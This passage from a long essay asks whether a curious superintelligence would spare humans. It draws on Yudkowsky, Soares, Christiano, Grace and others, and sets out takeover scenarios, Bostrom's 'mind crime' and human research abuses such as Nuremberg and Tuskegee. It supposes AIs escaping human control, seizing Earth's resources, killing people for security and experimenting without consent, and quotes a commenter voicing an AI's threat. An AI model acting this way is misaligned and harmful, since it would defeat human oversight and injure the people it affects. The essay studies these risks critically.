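People sometimes look into something for no clear reason and discover something valuable, which seems to give human curiosity an advantage over calculating what is worth investigating. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could learn from past discoveries which kinds of oddity tend to be worth a look. For instance, it might always investigate a strange squawk in the bathroom, but check a discoloured patch of ground only when that takes little effort. They add that human curiosity is not especially good at picking out what is useful, since students are often bored by the explanation of how lightning works, although it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

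An AI that worked this way would also stop experimenting at some point. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that wants only to eat the tastiest cheesecake. It spends a million years and a galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, until further improvements are too small to matter. Then it turns its other galaxies, up to a billion of them, into the best cheesecake it found, without ever getting bored or needing another experiment.

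Schmidhuber agrees with part of this. He told Fridman that a general problem-solving machine would discover for itself that curiosity is useful. In his 2008 paper he argued for building curiosity in from the start, so that a learner with limited computing power wouldn't have to discover it. That reason weakens as computing power grows. But Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could end up with something like curiosity as a goal of its own, as humans did.

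They go further and suggest that an AI that started out curious might replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. This is harder to reconcile with their argument that an AI that wanted only titanium cubes would refuse to start wanting happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would refuse to give that up. So their argument works well against the idea that intelligence automatically brings curiosity, but less well against Musk's plan to build curiosity in. The bigger problems for his plan are whether anyone can carry it out and whether the AI would be curious about people.

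### Would records and simulations be enough?

A superintelligence that wanted to learn about humans might not need to keep them alive. Alexander predicts that a curious one would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and run simulations. He thinks it might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles. Most of its simulated humans could be crude, like the citizens of the video game *SimCity*, if that used fewer resources and was enough for it to learn what it wanted.

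*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, considers an AI that values humans as part of its own history. It might preserve human brains or keep a digital file of how people's atoms were arranged. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine the AI selling the file to aliens, who might run copies of people in a kind of zoo. Laboratories already keep frozen embryos and sperm of mouse strains that have no living members.

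Under Schmidhuber's theory, such records are also worth keeping. He calls the data "holy" and says never to throw it away if there is room to store it. He estimates that everything one person senses in a lifetime would fit into about 37 terabytes, roughly the capacity of two large hard drives.

But a record covers only what has already happened, and Musk's AI wants to see what happens next. It may be impossible to simulate human history accurately, because small errors grow. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would then extend useful forecasts by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. The weather affects harvests, wars and who meets whom. A superintelligence could probably simulate many possible futures for humanity, but it would have trouble predicting which one would happen.

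Schmidhuber suspects that nothing in the universe is truly random and that a short program may compute all of it. Even if he is right, the AI would have to find and run that program, and running it in full detail might take as much computing as the universe itself.

The difficulty of simulating history gives a superintelligence a weaker reason to keep people alive than it seems to. Schmidhuber's AI would find an event that nobody could have learned to predict as boring as static. If the AI wants to know what civilisations like ours tend to do, many approximate histories may be more useful to it than a single real one. It needs living people only for patterns that it could learn but cannot get from its records or simulations.

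A superintelligence might need living humans, at least at first, to check its model of how people respond to something new. A simulation is only as good as the knowledge behind it, and researchers keep discovering that their models leave something out, as they did when the drug TGN1412 harmed people but not monkeys. The need for such checks is probably the best reason to think a curious AI would keep some humans, but it becomes weaker as the AI's model improves, just as better cell tests reduce the need for mice.

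A simulation good enough to replace people might also contain minds that can suffer. Alexander doesn't know whether simulated humans would be conscious, and he expects the AI would not care. People who think a perfect copy of someone is still that person might count being simulated as survival, but the copies would have no more control over their lives than a laboratory mouse.

### The value of waiting

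Extinction is hard to undo, which gives even an AI that doesn't care about humans a reason to hesitate before causing it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974, using decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. If you may learn more later and only one of your options is irreversible, keeping your options open has value in itself.

Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023) made this argument to a future AI in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an open letter on the forum LessWrong. They write that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn much more than it knows now, and that it may discover a reason to want humans. It might be able to recreate people after killing them, but that could take more resources than keeping them alive. If it is determined to kill everyone, they ask it at least to make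 sure that it can bring people back.

Suppose an AI could gain 10 units of value by using Earth for something else. It thinks living humans have a 10% chance of turning out to be worth 60 units to it, and are otherwise worth nothing. Waiting to find out would lose it 1 unit.

| Choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Use Earth now | 10 |
| Keep humans permanently | 0.1 × 60 = 6 |
| Wait, then decide | 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 14 |

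Waiting is the best choice, even though keeping humans permanently is the worst. But nine times out of ten, the AI finds that it has no use for humans and takes Earth anyway. If the AI lost more than 5 units by waiting, it would not wait. With these numbers, it would also do better not to wait if it could recreate people from a record for less than 20 units. It could then take the 10 units now and, in the one case in ten where people turned out to be valuable, bring them back.

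A commenter on the letter, writing as the AI, reached the same conclusion. The AI would probably keep humans "in some form" for a while, because this would take few resources, but it would eventually work out the best strategy. "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long," it warned. Another commenter worried that such appeals could lead to something worse than extinction, since they give an AI no reason to make people's lives worth living.

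The economist James Miller, the letter's first author, later put the chance of human survival at 10 to 40%. His best hope, in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, is that even unaligned AIs would see some practical benefit in preserving people and giving them a small share of the universe's resources. He calls the estimate cautious, and it is a judgment rather than a calculation. The argument from irreversibility supports a delay, which could be valuable if people used the time well, but not lasting safety.

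### What would it cost to keep everyone?

The letter also argues that keeping people alive would take very little of what an AI could have. If the rest of the solar system gets about two billion times as much sunlight as Earth, an AI that could collect the rest would give up about one part in two billion by leaving Earth its sunlight. The same share of a £50,000 annual income would be about a four-hundredth of a penny.

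Keeping humans alive would require a superintelligence to give up much more at the beginning, when its computers and factories would be on Earth and its first power stations would compete with people for land, water and energy. Later, if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would have to deliberately leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

More importantly, an AI would need a reason to keep people alive even if doing so took few resources. Keeping one surplus mouse for another year would cost a laboratory very little, but laboratories kill millions of them because they have nothing to gain by keeping them. If an AI valued people even slightly, it would matter a great deal that keeping them took so little, and Miller's hope is most plausible in this case. But if it valued only what it could learn from people, it would compare the resources needed to keep everyone with those needed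 to keep a sample.

### How many people would be enough?

None of the arguments about information clearly requires eight billion people. Take an AI that wants to make sure it doesn't miss rare human traits. If a fraction p of people have a trait, the chance that a random sample of n people includes nobody with it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, this has to be no more than 0.05, so n is about 3/p when p is small. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20.)

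| How common the trait is | People needed | Share of 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.00004% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 0.04% |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 3.6% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 36% |

A sample of three million people would be about the size of Uruguay's population. A person picked at random would have roughly a 1 in 2,800 chance of being in it.

One person with a rare trait is not much use for an experiment. The calculation for comparing two groups of mice gave 16 animals per group to detect a large effect. To have a 95% chance of finding 16 people with a one-in-a-million trait, the AI would need a sample of about 23 million, less than 0.3% of humanity. Alternatively, it could test everyone once, find about 8,300 people with the trait, and keep only those it wanted.

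For questions about typical people, the numbers are far smaller. To estimate the share of humanity with some trait to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, an AI would need a random sample of at most about 9,600 people. This figure hardly changes with population size.

A few thousand people could also preserve most of humanity's genetic variation. A population of N people who mate at random loses about 1/(2N) of its variation each generation. With 5,000 people, that is 0.01% per generation, or about 1% over 100 generations. Real groups lose variation faster, because some people have many children and others have none, but a careful breeder could limit this. A group this size would still lack most of the very rare variants, which the AI could store as data or frozen cells.

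Some questions would require many more people. A few thousand people could not sustain a stock exchange, a film industry, a world war or thousands of languages. An AI curious about how large societies develop might want several of them, perhaps with hundreds of millions of people each. If it also wanted to see how they develop without interference, it would have a reason to leave them alone. This kind of curiosity comes closest to what Musk hopes for. For that to happen, the AI would have to care about large-scale human history in particular, be unable to simulate it well enough, and keep finding it worth the space.

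## Would anything restrain a superintelligence that experimented on humans?

A superintelligence that wanted to watch whole societies develop might leave people alone. One with narrower questions, such as how fear works or how long people can go without sleep, would have a reason to experiment on them. Several things restrain people who experiment on animals. Healthy animals give better data, animals cost money, many researchers feel sympathy for them, outsiders sometimes step in, and the law sets limits. Any of these restraints might be missing if the experimenter were an AI.

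### Healthy subjects and better data

Scientists who want better cages often argue that stressed animals give unreliable results. The same concern for reliable results could restrain an unaligned AI, because it requires no concern for the subject. An AI studying how a healthy immune system responds to a virus would need people who were well fed, rested and reasonably calm.

But an AI studying grief would need grieving people, just as researchers studying motor neurone disease needed mice that had it, and bred them. A superintelligence might also learn to correct for bad conditions. If it knew how much confinement raises blood pressure, it could subtract that amount from its measurements and keep people confined.

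People behave differently when they know someone is watching, which is why psychologists sometimes hide the purpose of a study. An AI that wanted to know how free people live would therefore have a reason to leave them free. But it could get much the same data from people who wrongly believed they were free.

### Would cost restrain it?

Cost limits how many animals laboratories use, but it also leads to small cages and early deaths. An AI could face similar pressures. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *If Anyone Builds It* that even farmers who know their cattle individually don't let them choose mates, because breeding affects profits. Some companies are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed there will be far fewer cows.

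As with surplus mice, the fact that keeping everyone alive would take few resources is no reason to do it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by MIRI, the research institute where he works, Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts. Eight billion people therefore need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

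Eliezer Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of Bernard Arnault's roughly $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but he would do so only if he wanted to.

Soares adds a security reason for killing people in his post *But why would the AI kill us?*. Humans who had built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first, and he thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them. A commenter replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person and still use little energy compared with what people's bodies use. If so, an AI would have little security reason to kill people, but the guards would also make it practically impossible to escape from an experiment.

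### Would slight concern for humans be enough?

Egg farmers face pressure to treat hens better because other people care about hens. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that this works only if someone who cares also has some power. By the same reasoning, a curious AI would treat people well only if it, or something that could influence it, cared about them.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI might well care enough to let people live. In a comment on Soares's post, he guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Keeping Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month. With so little to gain, he argued, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources.

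Christiano points out that most societies would spend far more than $100 a year, about a trillionth of humanity's resources, on many goals, such as preserving the environment or avoiding the deaths of people they mostly don't care about. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, so he doubts anyone can be confident it would care nothing about the civilisation that created it. He has also argued that humans, the only highly intelligent species we can observe, spend more than a millionth of their resources helping weaker creatures.

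Even Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, though he was arguing against people who put it near 99%. A single species is also weak evidence about minds in general, and AIs develop very differently from animals.

Companies train AI models on vast amounts of human writing, including codes of research ethics and the testimony of people who suffered in experiments, and then reward the models for behaving considerately. A superintelligence developed from such models might consider it wrong to experiment on people without their consent.

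However, human writing contains two sets of norms about research subjects. Researchers normally need permission from humans, but they may use animals without it if the expected knowledge justifies the harm. An AI that learned both sets would have to decide which applied to humans. It might give other AIs the most protection, as people do for their own kind, or it might judge by intelligence and treat humans as researchers treat mice. For the stricter norms to restrain it, it would have to learn that they protect humans in particular, or anyone able to refuse, and keep accepting this when nobody could force it to.

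Good behaviour during training is also weak evidence of what an AI would do with much more power, since different goals can produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their book's online supplement, that an AI acting nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice.

Their main reply to Christiano's argument is that there are many ways to care slightly about people, and most of them would turn out badly. People who love nature might still want to remove parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly edit them to suit its other preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares give several more examples, which they do not intend as predictions:

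- The AI grants every wish, and humanity dies the first time somebody wishes for its destruction.
- It holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts nearly all living things equally and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

Christiano has replied that ordinary kindness is less fragile than this. Someone who tries to help a creature and sees that it hates the help will usually try something else, even without a complete theory of what the creature wants. In the discussion under his post, Soares considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved version of humans rather than keep the people who already exist.

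Christiano's reply is persuasive if the AI's concern includes listening to people. Dogs do well with owners who notice what they enjoy, even though the owners have only a rough idea of what it is like to be a dog. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nothing guarantees this kind of concern, and nobody yet knows how to check whether an AI has it.

Even the right kind of concern protects people better from neglect than from experiments. Suppose an AI would give up to a millionth of its resources to spare humanity some serious harm. If leaving people alone takes a billionth, it will leave them alone. But if it values the results of a harmful experiment as much as a hundred-thousandth of its resources, ten times the most it would give up to prevent the harm, it will do the experiment. Keeping people alive would still take few resources, but that doesn't protect them here, because sparing them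 also means giving up the knowledge.

People can care about animals and still experiment on them. Many laboratory workers like their animals, and some were distressed by the culls of 2020 but still did the killing. Christiano himself lists preferences that conflict with people's survival or wellbeing among the main dangers after a takeover. Strong curiosity about people could be such a preference.

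### Could several AIs restrain one another?

Ridglan Farms let laboratory beagles go because a prosecutor and two charities had power over the farm or something to offer it. People held by a superintelligence would need help from an outsider at least as strong as their captor, which probably means another AI.

Scott Alexander described a hopeful scenario on Astral Codex Ten in which many people have their own AIs and give them different goals, so no single goal determines the future. Governments can defend themselves against other governments and control roughly what happens in their own territory, as they do today. That would leave some room for human freedom. In this scenario, people who object to an experiment could use their own AIs to stop it.

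Alexander's scenario depends on the AIs following human orders. If none of them cares about people or obeys anyone who does, having more of them only adds keepers, none of whom would defend people. Yudkowsky argues that a group of uncaring superintelligences would take Earth's sunlight just as a single one would. Rivalry between collectors did not help the last great auks either, because it raised the price of their skins.

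Rivalry could also be dangerous. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Moving a few days faster would hardly change the AIs' total resources, but it could give one AI a much larger share. An AI at war might therefore use up land and energy that people need, even if it would have spared those people in peacetime.

One AI among many that cared about people might still be enough to protect them. If it had a thousandth of the AIs' combined resources, and the others would gain only a billionth of those resources by killing people, it could give them a hundred times that gain and keep almost everything it had. It would have to give more if the others wanted people for research. The bargain also depends on the AIs being able to trust one another, and on some of them caring about people.

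Christiano mentions outsiders whose existence the AI could only suspect. Humans might keep control of AI in some other part of the universe, or in a version of history that went differently. They could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that treat people kindly. An AI that really had won could not be sure that it wasn't in such a simulation.

Suppose a superintelligence thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that it was in a simulation whose makers would reward kindness with a hundredth of a universe. Kindness would then be worth a hundred-millionth of a universe to it, which is ten times what it would give up by keeping people alive if that took a billionth of a universe. Soares finds this type of argument relatively implausible, and another commenter compared it to a desperate last throw. The AI might also be able to tell a simulation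 from reality, or conclude that nobody would bother to run one. It would have a reason to be kind only in the ways that it expected the simulators to reward.

### Who would enforce a law?

Most countries already forbid experiments on people without consent, so an AI that experimented on prisoners would usually be breaking the law. But inspectors, courts and licences work because a government can punish a laboratory or close it. A government could not do that to a superintelligence that had escaped human control.

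Law could have more effect earlier, while governments can still decide which AIs companies may build. Alexander argues that the companies' own design choices matter too. If Musk built an AI that followed his orders, he could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began cutting people open, but he would lose that control if he made curiosity its ultimate goal.

Some people obey laws that nobody enforces because they think they should. British laboratories, for example, report most of their own breaches, though they also have to worry that someone else will report them. An AI might obey unenforced laws too, but only if its developers managed to make respect for the law one of its goals. Giving an AI reliable goals is the problem that Musk's appeal to curiosity is supposed to make easier.

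### Could people negotiate?

Unlike mice, humans can describe what an experiment feels like, refuse to take part, and offer to cooperate in exchange for better treatment. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that such abilities matter a great deal. It responds to the common claim that a superintelligence would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. In Grace's view, ants could do useful work for people, but people don't trade with them because the two cannot communicate.

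Grace estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 if they ate sugar. For perhaps $5 a day, they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria more cheaply than a person. They could also leave people's houses in return for a plate of honey in the garden. People can't offer ants these deals, but an AI could certainly make offers to people.

Human cooperation could be valuable in research. A scientist who wants to know whether a mouse is in pain has to infer it from the animal's face or behaviour, but a person can say where it hurts and whether a drug helped. An AI might get better answers from willing volunteers than from frightened prisoners, and might offer them comfort or freedom in return. This ability to cooperate seems the most promising difference between humans and laboratory animals.

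The economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage appears to help too. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns in 26 hours of work, while Sylvania needs 50 hours. Freedonia is faster at making both, especially buns. If it makes all 60 buns the two countries need and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia's work falls to 25 hours and Sylvania's to 45, so even the less productive country gains from trade.

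Yudkowsky points out that the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. If Freedonia could use Sylvania's land to produce more than Sylvania's people offer in trade, it might prefer to take the land. Horses could still pull carts after cars became common, but their work was often worth less than their hay. Similarly, a volunteer's answers would have to be worth more to an AI than anything else it could do with the resources the volunteer needs.

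An AI would also have other ways to get the answers. It might read them directly from people's brains, or use humans only until it could predict what they would say. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that if a superintelligence wanted a range of perspectives, it could design minds far more varied than human ones. They add that people would mostly slow it down, as a human partner now slows down a chess program.

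Grace accepts that AIs will probably eventually be able to do everything people do. She doubts that this will happen as soon as AIs become powerful, so people might stay useful for a while. A promise an AI made during that time would protect people afterwards only if the AI kept it once it no longer benefited from doing so.

Trading with a subject is also different from respecting its refusal. Some laboratories train monkeys to hold out an arm for an injection in return for a treat. This is better for the monkey than being held down, and easier for the staff. But if the monkey refuses, the staff usually find another way to give the injection.

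### Could people understand what they were agreeing to?

Even an AI that asked permission might find it hard to get an informed answer. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines people who want to do whatever ants would want. In one story, these people enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside ant colonies. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they have no concept of a farm, and nobody could explain it to them.

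In another story, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they could understand physics, having long since given up asking them. Conitzer worries that a superintelligence would have options that human concepts describe poorly, so people could not give it useful instructions. Consent faces the same difficulty, because a person can hardly agree to an experiment if nothing the AI could say would convey what it was going to do to them.

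Humans are much better than ants at learning new ideas, and many agreements need only simple ones. Grace notes that "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a useful offer to ants. People could understand terms as simple as "this will hurt" or "you may leave whenever you like". Patients who join drug trials rarely understand the chemistry, but they can still make a reasonable decision if the doctor is honest about the risks. An AI could let people refuse even experiments it could not fully explain to them.

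### The Nuremberg Code

Human researchers have not always respected refusal either. During the Second World War, German doctors experimented on concentration camp prisoners. At Dachau they put men in freezing water and in low-pressure chambers that imitated high altitude, and many died. At Ravensbrück, a camp for women, they tested drugs on Polish prisoners, whom other prisoners called "the rabbits", by cutting open their legs and infecting the wounds.

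In 1943 the women protested in writing to the camp's commandant, and the doctors carried out further operations by force. The doctors could understand every objection, at least through an interpreter. Some also used their victims' accounts of pain or confusion as data.

An American military court in Nuremberg tried 23 doctors and officials after Germany's defeat, and some of the Ravensbrück women testified. The court's judgment in August 1947 set out ten principles for research on humans, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". The subject must be free from force and deception and know enough about the experiment and its dangers to make a sensible decision. Another principle lets subjects end the experiment if they feel unable to continue. This is the basis of informed consent, which most countries now require for medical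 research.

The Code also says that experiments on humans should build on the results of animal experiments. It therefore protects humans, who have a right to refuse, partly by relying on experiments on animals, which have no such right.

When the abuses took place, Germany already had government guidelines from 1931 that required consent for experiments on people, and a 1933 law that restricted painful experiments on animals. Neither protected the prisoners, whose interests the regime had decided not to count. Their testimony had consequences only after the Allies defeated Germany.

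The Nuremberg Code did not end abuse by itself. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease developed. It told them they were getting treatment, but withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure. The study continued for 25 years after the Code. It ended after Peter Buxtun, who had worked for the service and objected internally for years, gave the story to the press. Congress then passed a law in 1974 that led to ethics review of federally funded research on people.

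These researchers belonged to the same species as their subjects and could talk with them. The victims could protest and testify, which eventually made the truth much harder to hide. But speaking helped them only when someone who cared also had power over the researchers. An AI that understood people perfectly would be under no more pressure to listen than the researchers were.

### Mind crime

An AI might run its experiments on simulated people, and this could be worse than keeping real ones. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm an AI does to conscious beings inside its own computations. He imagined an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulated humans to learn about psychology and society, exposes them to various stimuli, studies their reactions, and destroys them once it can learn nothing more from them. Bostrom compared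 destroying them to how scientists routinely kill laboratory rats at the end of an experiment.

Nathan Rourke's 2025 book *Mind Crime* uses the term more broadly, for the abuse, exploitation and suffering of digital minds, according to the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped.

Simulated people could suffer only if a computer program can be conscious, and nobody knows whether that is possible. The philosopher Preston Greene writes that most specialists in the philosophy of mind think mental states do not depend on the material that produces them. If they are right, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person could have experiences. But if consciousness requires living cells, simulated people would feel nothing, even if they acted as though they were in pain.

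Researchers would have good reason to want simulations that follow the laws of nature and let them change the starting conditions. Greene calls such simulations a "holy grail" for many kinds of research. Researchers could use them to see what would have happened if one event had gone differently, and to separate causes from coincidences.

An AI could get subjects even more alike than inbred mice by making exact copies of one simulated person. If it treated one copy and left the other alone, any difference between them would come from the treatment or from randomness in the simulation. The AI could then delete both copies and start again from the same moment, as many times as it wanted.

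Exact copies reduce the number of subjects needed to answer a question about one person, but an AI that wanted to know about people in general would still need many different ones. Detecting an average difference of a hundredth of a standard deviation takes about 157,000 people in each group, or 314,000 in all, by the formula for comparing two groups. A thousand such comparisons, each with new people, would take 314 million. Laboratories rarely look for effects this small in mice, because mice cost money and take up space. An AI that could create a person as easily as a file might have much less reason to limit itself to larger effects.

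The restraints on animal research would be very weak for a superintelligence that experimented on simulated people. A simulated person needs no food, cage or medical care, and an AI could restore a damaged one from a saved copy instead of looking after it. The law also gives simulated people nothing comparable to the protection it gives animals. *The Interests of Digital Minds*, a paper on Bostrom's website, cites British project licences as a sign that even a laboratory mouse gets some consideration, but those licences do not cover simulations.

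Outsiders might never find out. Alex Pacheco photographed the monkeys at Silver Spring, but an investigator looking at a computer would see only numbers changing. Mind crime could also happen while an AI appeared harmless and under control, since it need not affect anything outside the computer. An AI asked only to predict human behaviour accurately might create conscious people to do so.

An AI would not commit mind crime if it answered its questions with simpler models, and a crude model of a crowd probably feels nothing. But it would have no reason of its own to check whether its models could suffer unless it cared about their suffering. Even if simulated people described their suffering clearly, the AI could record their words as results.
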